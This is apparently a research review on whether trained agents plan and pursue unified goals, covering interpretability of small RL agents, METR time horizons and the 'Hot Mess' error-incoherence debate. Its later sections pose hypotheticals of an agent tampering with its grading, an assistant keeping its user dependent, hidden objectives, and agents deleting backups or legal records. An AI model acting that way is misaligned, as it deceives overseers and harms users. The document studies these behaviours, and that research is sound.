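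If α is 0.5, planning and carrying out ten steps takes 15 units of time. In a familiar maze, the fast policy might cover the same distance in ten steps, so planning would take 5 units longer. In an unfamiliar maze, the fast policy might need 40 steps, so planning would save 25 units. In general, planning saves time when the fast policy would need more than (1 + α)k steps to get equally far.

The agent can't know in advance how many steps its fast policy will need, so it instead estimates how uncertain the group of networks that make up that policy is about what to do. It uses this estimate, its distance from the goal, its last choice and a short history of these values to decide whether to react or plan, and how far ahead to plan. Labiosa and Hanna tested this in five environments, including a maze and a box-pushing task. They normally used 20 tasks in each environment, half of them familiar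 to the fast policy. The agents reached their goals in less time than agents that always reacted or always planned.

In another experiment, the fast policy learned during training by copying the planner's actions. As the policy improved, the agent planned less, and eventually it only reacted. An agent may therefore use search to learn a task and then stop searching, so researchers who examined only the finished agent would find a set of stored responses. This outcome depends on tasks repeating. If a project brought a new kind of problem every week, the fast policy would stay uncertain and the agent would have a reason to keep planning.

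This partly supports both sides of the dispute. Unfamiliar situations favour search, at least when the agent already has a working planner. Labiosa and Hanna gave their agents one, so the agents only had to learn when to use it. A task's length alone doesn't favour search, because an agent can store responses to a thousand familiar steps.

### The four properties

Of the four properties, only the world model is backed by a proof. The office temp from the beginning of this report illustrates how far that result goes. If he could plan good journeys for every saleswoman to every town, a colleague could work out from his choices how reliable each train line is. The colleague could learn almost nothing if the temp only ever booked the 8:15 to Leeds, even if he did so for years.

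Planning by lookahead has an advantage when an agent has no reliable habit to fall back on. A temp who books travel, for example, can work from memory on an ordinary day but benefits from planning ahead during a strike. A capable agent on a long task is therefore likely to use both habit and planning, and researchers who want to observe its planning should look at the moments when something unexpected happens.

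The theorem's goals require a kind of persistence, since the robot must return to the button after every press. Without a deadline, a very simple mechanism is enough, because even a robot that wanders at random eventually returns. With a deadline, the robot would need a faster way back, which could be a new plan or a memorised route.

None of this work gives a reason to expect a unified objective. The robot at the lift, the models that craft potions and the agents in the maze all receive their targets from outside, and those targets can change from task to task.

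## What interpretability work has found inside small trained agents

Interpretability researchers examine a particular agent's network to try to find out whether the agent plans and what it is trying to achieve, which theorems about capable agents don't settle. Each time the network processes an image, it computes thousands of intermediate numbers called activations. Researchers look for activations that vary with something meaningful, such as the location of a coin. They then change those activations and check whether the agent's behaviour changes as they predicted.

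### The mouse that sometimes ignores the cheese

Besides the CoinRun agent, Langosco and colleagues trained agents on a Procgen maze game in which a mouse starts in the bottom-left corner and has to reach a piece of cheese. One of these agents was trained only on mazes with the cheese somewhere in the 5-by-5 block of squares at the top right. When the cheese can be anywhere, this agent sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner, though in a few mazes it goes to neither.

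Mini and colleagues examined the agent's network, which has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position in an image. The network has no memory, so it chooses each move from the current image alone.

They first tried to predict the mouse's choice from the layout of the maze. From 10,000 random mazes, they kept the 5,239 in which the cheese was outside the training block and the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some fork. Always guessing "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time, and a simple statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4% of the time. Three things each made the mouse more likely to go for the cheese: the cheese being near the corner, few steps from the fork, or close to the fork in a straight line, ignoring walls.

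Mini and colleagues conclude that the mouse has several goals and that the context determines which one it pursues. But a mouse with a single objective could show much of the same pattern. If it valued both the cheese and the corner and disliked walking, always at the same rates, it would fetch nearby cheese and skip distant cheese.

The straight-line distance is better evidence for context-dependent goals. If the cheese is 12 steps from the fork in two mazes, but just behind a wall in one of them, a mouse that cared only about consequences would have no reason to choose differently. The actual mouse is more likely to go for cheese that looks close. The effect is small, since removing the straight-line distance from the fork lowers the model's accuracy only from 82.4% to 81.7%. Mini and colleagues also checked 13 networks, including this one, whose training blocks ranged from 3 by 3 to 15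 by 15 squares. Visual closeness to the fork made the mouse more likely to choose the cheese in nine of them, had no effect in three and had the opposite effect in one.

During training, the cheese could be in any of 25 squares, so going to the corner and stopping there wouldn't have earned full reward. In the online discussion of the study, one of the researchers takes this as evidence against the idea that training selects a single goal that maximises reward. But the policy as a whole could still have earned nearly all the reward by heading towards the corner and turning aside for nearby cheese. The networks trained with cheese only in the corner square, or only within a 2-by-2 block there, never pursued cheese outside the top-right region. That fits shard theory's claim that reward strengthens whichever computations led to it, since those networks hardly needed to look for cheese.

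### A belief or a desire?

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers. Mini and colleagues looked through them and found eleven whose highest values follow the location of the cheese. They replaced the activations in these eleven channels with ones from a different maze. The mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The second figure would be close to zero if the channels carried only the location of the cheese, so they probably carry other information too.

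The researchers could also redirect the mouse by setting one of the network's 32,768 activations at that point to a high value. The mouse then often headed for the matching part of the maze. They measured this by calculating the typical probability that the mouse would take each step of the direct path to a chosen square. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average was 0.647 when they changed one channel and 0.695 when they changed all eleven. These probabilities are per step, so even at 0.695 the mouse would complete a ten-step path without a wrong move only 2.6% of the time, although it might still arrive after a detour. Moving the real cheese worked better than any of these changes, so other parts of the network must also help the mouse find it.

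In the discussion, a critic asked why the researchers described one of these channels as part of the mouse's motivation, when it might only encode a belief about where the cheese is. If someone moves the cheese, the mouse's belief should change rather than its motivation. The critic also doubted that editing beliefs would reliably control a more intelligent agent, because its complicated plans would make the effect of each edit hard to predict.

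One of the researchers replied that a motivation must ultimately consist of computations that aren't motivations. On this view, "cheese-seeking" is whatever part of the network attracts the mouse to a location that changes with the cheese's position, so a channel that encodes that location is part of cheese-seeking. Another reply was that different cheese channels seem to trigger pursuit under slightly different conditions.

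Another experiment favours the critic's reading. Mini and colleagues recorded the network's activations in a maze with and without cheese, and called the difference the "cheese vector". Subtracting it made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding it should have made the mouse keener if the vector represented how much the mouse wanted cheese, but would do little if it represented where the cheese was, because the network already detected the cheese. The researchers think that subtracting the vector mostly hides the cheese, although in some mazes the mouse behaved differently from when the cheese was really gone.

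Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner attracted the mouse there. Adding the corner vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects. So the attractions to cheese and corner seem to be at least partly separate, as shard theory would predict, though a fixed rule may still compare them.

A clearer test of desire would change which of several objects an agent prefers without changing its information about where they are. Other researchers later came close to this with Heist, a Procgen game in which the agent may need to collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, before it can reach a gem. They trained a smaller network with five convolutional layers, then placed all four items in separate arms of a cross-shaped maze without locks. The agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it took the blue key first 93% of the time.

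The researchers then added the same number to every activation in one layer. With an offset of +4.8, the agent went for the green key 94% of the time, and with −5.8 it went for the red key 52% of the time. It could still navigate the maze. The network therefore appears to use much the same navigation mechanisms for different targets, which fits the idea that heuristics share one planner.

But the change may have affected something more like a belief than a goal. The network's channels had strongly negative activations in the areas that the agent still had to visit, which rose towards zero as it collected each key. Adding a positive number could imitate a later stage of the game, after the agent had taken the blue key. That doesn't explain why a negative number led it to the red key, and the researchers couldn't tell in advance which offset would select which item.

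### Reading a plan from a Sokoban agent

Neither of these studies looked for planning. The best evidence of planning in a small agent comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a character pushes boxes onto target squares in a walled grid. The version researchers use most has four boxes and four targets in an 8-by-8 grid. The character can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner that isn't a target makes the level impossible.

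Guez and colleagues at DeepMind introduced a network for such tasks in 2019. It has three layers, which it runs through three times before each move, and a memory that lets it keep working on a result from one move to the next. Its training was model-free and it had no built-in search procedure, but it did as well as some agents that had both a world model and built-in search.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained an agent of this design that solved 97.3% of levels it hadn't seen. They define planning as something close to goal-directed search, with the added condition that the plans must influence what the agent does. To test whether their agent plans in this sense, they used linear probes, which are simple models trained to predict a fact from a network's activations.

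For every square, one probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. A second probe predicted from which side the agent would next step onto the square. Each probe used only the 32 activations for that square in one layer and had 160 parameters, so it could do little calculation of its own. Both did far better than probes that received the picture of the board instead. When drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from the boxes to the targets.

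The researchers also tested whether the network stored its plan as a list of moves, such as "left, left, up, right". Probes for the agent's action at each of the next ten steps did only slightly better than probes given just the board. So the network seems to store its plan as a map, where the agent looks up the next move for its current position.

A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also altered the plan. They designed levels with a short and a long route, then edited the agent's activations to mark the short route as one it would never take and the start of the long route as part of its plan. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. Edits to the third layer succeeded in 98.8% of attempts when the route was for the agent and 80.6% when it was for a box, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for random edits of similar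 size. Edits to the first layer redirected boxes less often, in 56.2% of attempts.

Plans might be unusually easy to change on designed levels. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) tested a more precise version of the method on difficult standard levels. The researchers' probe predicted over 90% of box movements 50 steps ahead. Changing the plan for a box moved it in the chosen direction 49.3% of the time. The rate rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without getting the box stuck. So changes that would have ruined the level often failed. When the researchers stopped forcing a poor plan on the network, it usually found a better one and followed it. This is persistence in the sense used for the office temp, and a revised plan appears to produce it here.

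These changes all affected the agent's route, but none gave it a new aim, such as gathering the boxes in a corner. The maze and Heist studies changed where the agent was going but didn't show how it worked out a route there.

### Extra time to think

If the network builds its plan gradually, more computation should improve the plan. Bush and colleagues tested this by showing their agent the same board for five "thinking steps" before letting it move. This added 15 runs through the layers, and the probes' predictions became steadily more accurate. The researchers also examined the agent after every million moves during early training. It began to benefit reliably from thinking steps only once a plan could be decoded from it with the probes.

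In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues found that giving the agent six thinking steps increased its success rate by 4.7%, and that levels with longer solutions benefited more. Much of the improvement came from avoiding early mistakes. When the agent had no extra time to think on levels that required it, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too soon, which could block the other boxes.

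The agent had also found a way to get extra thinking time by itself. It couldn't choose to stand still, so it sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, even though every move reduced its reward. It did this mostly in the first five moves of a level. Its plan was worse than usual when it started a circle and then improved 60% faster per step than at other times. Giving the agent six thinking steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the early circles. When the researchers trained agents that could wait for a smaller penalty than moving, those agents replaced many of the circles with waiting.

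Most of the benefit of thinking steps appeared within the first 70 million steps of training. After that, it grew a little more and plateaued on hard levels, but slowly declined on medium levels. Taufeeque and colleagues speculate that the network had developed better heuristics for when to think on medium levels. If so, practice made deliberate planning less necessary, much as it did for Labiosa and Hanna's agents.

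### Local rules that add up to a search

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went on to explain how the network builds its plan. They inspected all 96 channels in its three layers and found that 59 store parts of the plan. For example, a high value at a square in a "right" channel means the agent will push a box right from that square. When they stopped these 59 channels from carrying information from one step to the next, the solve rate dropped by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Disabling 37 randomly chosen plan channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the larger number of plan channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

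Suppose a box has to reach a target below and to its right. The network first marks a few squares next to the box and the target. Its filters then extend these marks one square at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target, mostly in a straight line. Two routes begin to appear, one going down first and the other going right first. Where they compete for the same square, the route with the stronger activation suppresses the other. If they are equally good, a slight built-in bias towards "down" breaks the tie. When the researchers disabled the connections responsible for this suppression, both routes remained.

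The network can also abandon a route that runs into a wall. The wall produces negative values, and the same filters carry these back along the path, which erases its last few steps and lets an alternative develop. The filters contain part of a world model, since they represent how a push changes a box's position and which pushes are impossible.

Each of these steps is simple. A rule such as "if the box will be pushed right onto this square, plan to push it right again" looks like a heuristic, but many such rules applied repeatedly across the board produce something very like a search from both ends. At least in this network, then, "search" and "a bundle of heuristics" partly describe the same thing. This makes it easier to see how training could produce such a search gradually, because a rule that extends a route by one square is useful even before the other rules exist.

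Taufeeque and colleagues claim that their network is a real case of mesa-optimization in an agent. This is a stronger claim than many of the same researchers made in the 2024 study, which reported, with low confidence, that the network didn't search by generating several plans, rating them and choosing the best. That study found no sign that the network stored a value for each plan. In 2025 they suggested that the strength of the activations along a route acts as a rough value.

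The evidence for planning is strong, but it is less clear that the network represents an objective. Each move reduces the agent's reward, so an objective that matched its training should include route length, but the activations contain no measure of length to minimise. The agent usually takes the shorter route because the network connects the box to the target sooner along it, and the researchers exploited this to make the agent take the longer of two paths. In the 2024 study, probes for which target the agent would fill next also had little causal effect. The aim of getting boxes onto targets seems to lie in the rules that start and extend routes, rather than in a separate part that researchers could replace.

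The agent's plans are also limited in length. Researchers in 2024 replaced the final part of the network so that it could play on boards larger than those in training. On simple but long zigzag levels, it succeeded on boards up to 15 by 15 squares but failed on larger ones, however much time it had to think. The 2025 study suggests that activations can be too weak to keep a long route stable. When the researchers strengthened the route-extending filters by a factor of 1.4, the agent solved a level of 40 by 40 squares. Handling a longer horizon can therefore sometimes require only strengthening the mechanisms an agent already has.

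### Lookahead in a chess network

The best-known evidence from another game concerns Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program that normally combines a neural network with a hand-written search procedure. Jenner and colleagues (2024) studied only the network, which suggests a move after a single pass through its layers. In some positions, the activations for squares involved in later moves had an unusually large effect on the suggested move. When the network rated one line of play clearly best, a simple probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

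This is evidence of lookahead, but as Bush and colleagues point out, the study didn't investigate whether the network could plan more generally. Leela's network was also trained to predict the moves that the program's search favors, so the result shows that a network can learn lookahead from a search procedure. The Sokoban agent had no search to learn from and developed planning from reward alone.

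### Longer tasks or repeated computation?

The agents differ in several ways at once:

| | Maze | Heist | Sokoban | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 15 convolutional layers, no memory | 5 convolutional layers | 3 layers with memory, run 3 times per move | Transformer, one pass per move |
| Can the agent undo mistakes? | Yes | Mostly | Often not | Often not |
| World model | Tracks the cheese | Tracks areas still to visit | Partial model of how boxes move | Represents some future moves |
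| Lookahead | Not tested | Not tested | Strong evidence | Evidence in some positions |
| Persistence | Not tested directly | Not tested directly | Replaces a bad plan | Not tested |
| Unified objective | Some evidence against | Target changes with the stage of the game | Only one kind of task, so hard to test | Only one kind of task, so hard to test |

The Sokoban network's design makes planning easier because the network can run the same layers repeatedly and store a route for every square. But Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in networks whose designs favor it less. One network, with nine layers that each ran once per move, solved 94.2% of new levels, and five thinking steps let it solve a further 5.3% of medium-difficulty levels. Another, with a single layer that ran nine times, solved 84.9%, and thinking steps added only 0.8%.

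They also found preliminary evidence of planning in a network with 24 blocks of convolutional layers and no memory or repeated layers. Its plan for the boxes improved from block to block until about the tenth, and its plan for the agent's own movements improved until about the sixteenth. Planning in Sokoban therefore doesn't require a loop, though it may require many steps of computation in a row, which a network can get by reusing its layers or by having many of them.

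The task also affects the plan. Bush and colleagues trained an agent with the three-layer Sokoban design on Mini PacMan, where it eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it. They found little sign of a plan for the rest of the game. Probes could predict which squares the agent would visit over the next 16 steps, and its routes often seemed to lead to a nearby target, such as a pill. A long plan would be little use because the ghosts move. Training the same design produced long plans in Sokoban and short, changeable ones in Mini PacMan, but the games differ in much more than the horizon.

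The number of steps alone seems unlikely to explain why planning appears in Sokoban. Its levels end after at most 120 moves, and the agent takes about 30 moves or fewer on half the training levels, whereas a CoinRun level can last 1,000. Bush and colleagues also discounted future rewards more steeply in Sokoban. Their discount factor of 0.97 leaves a reward 30 steps away with about 40% of its weight, while Langosco and colleagues' factor of 0.999 leaves it with 97%. But Sokoban's steps depend on one another unusually strongly. A careless push on the third move can make the level impossible, even if the consequences become visible only on the thirtieth, whereas a mouse in a maze can walk back after a wrong turn.

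The maze agent may plan its routes. The mazes have no loops, so only one direct path leads to any square, and the agent has to work out which branch to take. Its 15 layers might do this by extending routes square by square, as the Sokoban network does. Mini and colleagues were looking for goals and didn't test for this.

None of these studies varied the horizon alone. The closest result is that thinking steps helped the Sokoban agent more on levels with longer solutions, but this compares levels within one trained network rather than networks trained on different solution lengths. A better experiment would train identical networks on Sokoban levels that need 10, 30 or 100 moves, with similar boards and the same number of boxes. A second set could train on the same levels but be able to pull boxes as well as push them. If plans appeared only in the first set, the cause would be irreversible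 mistakes rather than length.

Even that experiment would say little about a unified objective, because every Sokoban level asks for the same thing.

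## What frontier agents do as tasks get longer

When Nate Soares linked success at long tasks to wanting things in November 2023, language models could do only short tasks. GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, has a 50% time horizon of 3.5 minutes according to METR (2026). By early 2026, METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, roughly 200 times as long. If Soares is right, agents that can do such long tasks should also behave much more as if they want things. Researchers can now run these agents and observe how they behave.

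### How long the tasks are

The 12-hour figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR has few very long tasks and often has to guess how long they would take a person. The best models also complete so much of the task suite that the remaining tasks barely distinguish them. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the number literally, but it still changed her mind. In January 2026, her median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. By March, she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too low. In May, METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and it doesn't trust its measurements beyond that length.

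A tenfold increase in time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose fairly steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours is better evidence for Soares's argument, because the extra length there seems to require something more of the agent.

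METR designed these tasks to be self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a program can check. It found that agents do substantially worse when someone judges their work as a whole. METR also considers it hard to say what a horizon of months or years would mean, partly because most tasks that take people months involve working with others.

In November 2026, METR tried to fill some of these gaps with new measurements that include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to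 design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning has improved models most at coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

Agents also have shorter horizons on real research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the company's own research tasks. Between March and October, agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. That would put the 50% horizon somewhere near two to four hours. Success also varied with the kind of work, from 79% on tasks that involved monitoring a training run to only 25% on those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

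Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's chart, and forecasts based on it, greatly overstate the length of real tasks that AI can do. He thinks the gap is growing and blames it partly on benchmarks that favour tasks with a clear right answer. The comparison is rough, because METR and OpenAI used different tasks, models and ways of estimating human time. But both results suggest that agents cope best with long tasks when someone has already specified exactly what counts as success, which is when they least need a target of their own.

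In November 2026, the commentator Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof had 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Anthropic then used Claude to shorten it to 76,000. If the claim holds up, AI has helped to complete an extraordinarily long chain of dependent steps. But a theorem is an unusually stable target, because its statement doesn't change when attempts fail and an agent can reread it at the top of the file.

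By Soares's behavioural standard, an agent that completes a 12-hour debugging task wants to complete it, at least to some degree. Its success can't show whether it wants anything else, so it may be more useful to look at how agents fail.

### Two kinds of error

An agent that competently pursued the wrong goal should make the same kind of mistake again and again. An agent that simply lost its way should make different mistakes each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure which of these is closer to what current models do. They ran each model many times on the same question and divided its error into two parts:

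error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is how widely its individual answers scatter around that average. The researchers were mainly interested in the share of the error that comes from scatter:

error-incoherence = variance / error

This share can be high even if a model hardly ever makes a mistake, as two invented models illustrate.

| | Total error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
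|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 20% |
| Model B | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.009 | 90% |

Model B's total error is a tenth of model A's, and its scatter is less than half as large. It counts as far more incoherent only because it has almost no bias.

The researchers did this work in the summer of 2025, so the models are now old. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tests included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, questions about AI safety, and SWE-bench, in which an agent fixes real software problems and unit tests check its code. The researchers took at least 30 samples per question, each with a different random seed. For the science and general-knowledge questions, they also varied the worked examples in the prompt.

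The researchers then sorted the questions by how long the model reasoned about them, or by how many actions it took. Error-incoherence rose with length on every task and for every frontier model they measured. On SWE-bench, o3-mini started with the lowest error-incoherence and had the steepest rise, while o4-mini started higher and rose less. For some safety questions with no single right answer, they measured how much the content of the answers varied. Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time it was asked about being disconnected.

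Models reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain this result. Hägele and colleagues therefore compared attempts at the same question, splitting them into two groups at the median reasoning length. Accuracy was similar in both groups, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the group with longer reasoning. They found the same on SWE-bench when they split attempts by number of actions.

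Deliberately giving models a larger reasoning budget improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. The researchers think the extra room probably helps models go back and correct mistakes. So longer reasoning may not itself cause incoherent errors. When a model reasons for much longer than it usually does about a question, that may be a sign that it has got lost.

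Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were equally or less consistent, though the trend was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they improved more at heading for the right point on average than at reaching it reliably. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the correct objective sooner than they learned to carry out a long sequence of steps towards it. If frontier models develop in the same order, they would stop consistently pursuing wrong objectives before they stopped making inconsistent errors. However, every training example had the right objective, so training could not have taught the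 networks a different one.

Averaging E independent attempts divides the variance by E and leaves the bias unchanged. Averaging nine answers from model B would lower its variance from 0.009 to 0.001, and its error-incoherence from 90% to 50%. Experiments with o4-mini, using 320 samples per science question, confirmed this pattern. An agent acting in the world can rarely do the same, because actions such as deleting a customer's file can't be repeated and averaged.

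### The dispute over the measure

In *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) objects to the word "incoherence". Most people would use it for an agent that works against itself, but the "Hot Mess" paper uses it for the share of an agent's error that comes from variance rather than bias. A superhuman agent that made only tiny errors could score close to 100% if its bias were even smaller, and a rock, which always does the same thing, would be perfectly coherent. RobertM therefore doesn't find a high incoherence score reassuring. He accepts that the paper could have honestly reported that incoherence rises with task length, and most of his criticism concerns its claims about model size and future AI.

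Other readers thought even the result on length was close to inevitable. One commenter argued that people and models both make more slips on harder tasks, and that there is no reason to expect deliberate misbehaviour to increase at the same rate. The share of error that comes from slips would then rise for any model. The comparison between attempts at the same question answers part of this objection, since the question's difficulty is the same in both groups.

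The structure of the questions might also explain why answers vary more across longer attempts. A short argument may be able to support only one or two of the four answers, while a long one could reach any of them. Answers would then vary more across longer attempts with almost any system. To rule this out, researchers could write questions for which short and long arguments support the same number of wrong answers.

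The critics object most strongly to extrapolating from these experiments to very capable AI. In the experiment with the bowl-shaped surface, the smaller networks weren't good enough to find the lowest point. RobertM points out that this has little in common with an agent that can do what people want but prefers something else, though both would count as bias.

Hägele and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. A language model is a dynamical system, in which each word or action changes the system's state and so affects the next one. Among all possible dynamical systems, those that optimise a fixed objective are infinitely rare. RobertM quotes Claude Opus 4.5's reply that systems that write grammatical English are infinitely rare too. Training doesn't pick a system at random, so this rarity is little evidence of what training will produce. Companies are also training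 agents to stay on track during long tasks, and they advertise the agents' time horizons.

A better argument in the same part of the paper is that errors accumulate over a long task unless something corrects them, and that many actions are irreversible. This is also why training on long tasks should favour error correction, so the argument leads to opposite expectations about behaviour depending on how well the training works. So far the evidence fits both. Agents complete much longer tasks than they used to, so they must be correcting more of their errors or making fewer. When they still fail on a long task, the failure tends to differ from one attempt to the next.

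A commenter who defended the paper argued that widely scattered errors are some evidence against a competent agent with a wrong goal. An AI that is good at achieving almost anything will usually know which action best serves its objective, even if the objective is wrong, so it should choose the same action whenever it is in the same situation. An AI that picked a new objective at random each day would be unlikely to get very far with any of them. But the commenter thought a fair summary would call the results "extremely weak evidence" about whether much more capable AI will be confused or scheming.

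A member of the research team replied under RobertM's post and accepted several of the criticisms. The researcher said that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would describe the measure more precisely. The team hadn't studied how many errors a model makes, or whether the errors within one attempt fit together. The researcher also conceded that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially for superintelligence.

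In the revised version of their blog post, Hägele and colleagues use the term "error incoherence" and call their finding about length the most robust. They describe the relationship between a model's intelligence and its error incoherence as inconsistent, though they still write in one caption that larger and more intelligent systems are often more incoherent. They replaced a closing point about the dangers of unpredictable AI with one about the limits of their method, which needs tasks with well-defined targets and so can't reveal much about open-ended goals or hidden objectives. They kept a softer version of their main prediction, calling the results "a piece of evidence" that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of goals nobody trained for. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant, but gets distracted by French poetry and lets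 the reactor melt down.

### How scattered errors can hide a goal

A short calculation shows why a high score doesn't rule out a lasting goal. Suppose researchers give an agent the same task many times and record a 1 if it leaves the grading system alone and a 0 if it tampers with it. If the agent behaves well with probability p, then

error = 1 − p, bias² = (1 − p)², variance = p(1 − p),

and the error-incoherence is simply p. An agent that tampers with the grading every time scores 0%. An agent that tampers in one attempt out of ten scores 90%, even if it does so for the same reason each time. Any rare behaviour will look incoherent on this measure, and an agent that pursued a forbidden goal only when it saw a good opportunity would behave badly only rarely.

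The same formula helps explain the SWE-bench results, because the researchers recorded which unit tests the agent's code passed on each attempt. An agent whose code always passed one test and always failed another would have an average score of 50% and an error-incoherence of 0%. If its code passed each test half the time, its average score would be the same, but its error-incoherence would be 50%. So the rise in error-incoherence with longer action sequences means that the agent was less consistent about which tests its code failed. Software developers would want to know that, but it doesn't show what the agent was trying to do.

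An agent can also pursue one goal in different ways. Suppose an AI assistant has the goal of keeping its user dependent on it. In one attempt at a report, it leaves out the final calculation. In another, it lays out the spreadsheet so that nobody else can follow it. In a third, it does excellent work but recommends a second report. A researcher who compared the three versions would find three seemingly unrelated faults, unless they knew what to look for or noticed that each version left the user dependent on the assistant.

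In some situations, acting unpredictably is the best way to achieve a goal. One reader gave the example of games in which the ideal strategy is to randomise. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each move at random a third of the time can't be exploited by any opponent. If researchers chose one of the moves as the correct answer, they would find this player's errors very inconsistent.

Consistent errors don't prove that an agent has a goal either. The CoinRun agent, which a commenter cited as an AI that consistently pursues the wrong goal, would behave just as consistently if it followed a simple "go right" rule. Measuring how incoherent an agent's errors are therefore can't show whether it has a unified objective or a bundle of heuristics, because a bundle of very reliable heuristics would fail the same way every time, while a unified agent that was uncertain about its situation might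 not.

Whether errors within one attempt fit together, which the research team said it hadn't studied, is closer to the question. A programming agent looking for a fault in a payment system might decide early in one attempt that the database is to blame and spend 200 steps investigating it. On the next attempt, it might blame the network and pursue that just as persistently. Its errors would vary widely between attempts, even though it was highly persistent within each one. Each target would come from a guess in the first few steps and disappear when the attempt ended. Soares would say that this agent wants something, and Christiano would add that what it wants changes with each attempt.

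Some commenters on RobertM's post discussed whether more capable agents need unified goals. One thought that Google is less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, though it is obviously more capable. People also get better at individual projects as they learn, but those projects needn't all contribute to a larger one. Someone can take up acrobatics, for example, without asking how it fits with their other projects.

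Another participant replied that this confuses having many unrelated goals with undermining yourself, like someone who keeps making the same commitment and then abandoning it. An agent could have many unrelated goals and rarely undermine itself. The distinction is useful because an agent has to avoid undermining itself to succeed at a long task, but it doesn't have to have fewer goals.

### Losing track of the task

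A second way to study failure is to read through an agent's run and find where it went wrong. For *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 runs by agents based on GPT-5 variants and Claude 4 models. The tasks involved websites, operating systems, databases and physical manipulation, such as stacking blocks.

The researchers defined a task's length as the smallest number of useful actions that would complete it, to distinguish long tasks from short ones on which an agent wastes time. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200, for example, has a length of eight, even if an agent gets stuck and takes 50 actions. The researchers lengthened the database and operating system tasks by adding steps that the agent couldn't skip, and the website and manipulation tasks by joining several separate tasks into one.

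Performance fell sharply as tasks got longer, and planning errors and memory failures became the main causes of failure. In one database example, an agent deleted the backup before it had finished transferring the data, so nothing remained to restore when the transfer failed. The memory failures include what the researchers call catastrophic forgetting, in which an agent loses a constraint it was given earlier. The researchers conclude that larger models alone won't be enough, and that agents need better planning, memory and control while they work.

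None of these typical failures looks like the pursuit of a rival goal. The agent that deleted the backup, for example, was presumably not trying to lose the data. This supports the industrial-accident view of 2025 agents more directly than error-incoherence does, because it comes from examining what the agents did when they failed.

But forgetting a constraint can do more harm than forgetting the goal. Suppose a company asks an agent to reduce its storage costs without deleting any legal records. If the agent forgets the goal, it stops working or switches to something harmless. If it forgets only the constraint, it keeps trying to cut costs and may delete the records because they take up storage. Its persistence then makes the accident worse. An observer who saw only that the records were deleted might conclude that the agent had wanted to destroy evidence.

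The study has some weaknesses. A language model classified the failures, and the researchers checked its labels against human labels on only 40 runs. Agreement, measured by kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the amount expected by chance), was 0.84 between the model and the human labels and 0.61 between the human annotators, so even experts often disagreed about why an agent had failed. Some of the longer tasks are also just several short tasks in a row. METR wouldn't count those as long, though the agent did have to avoid disturbing one part of the work while it did another.

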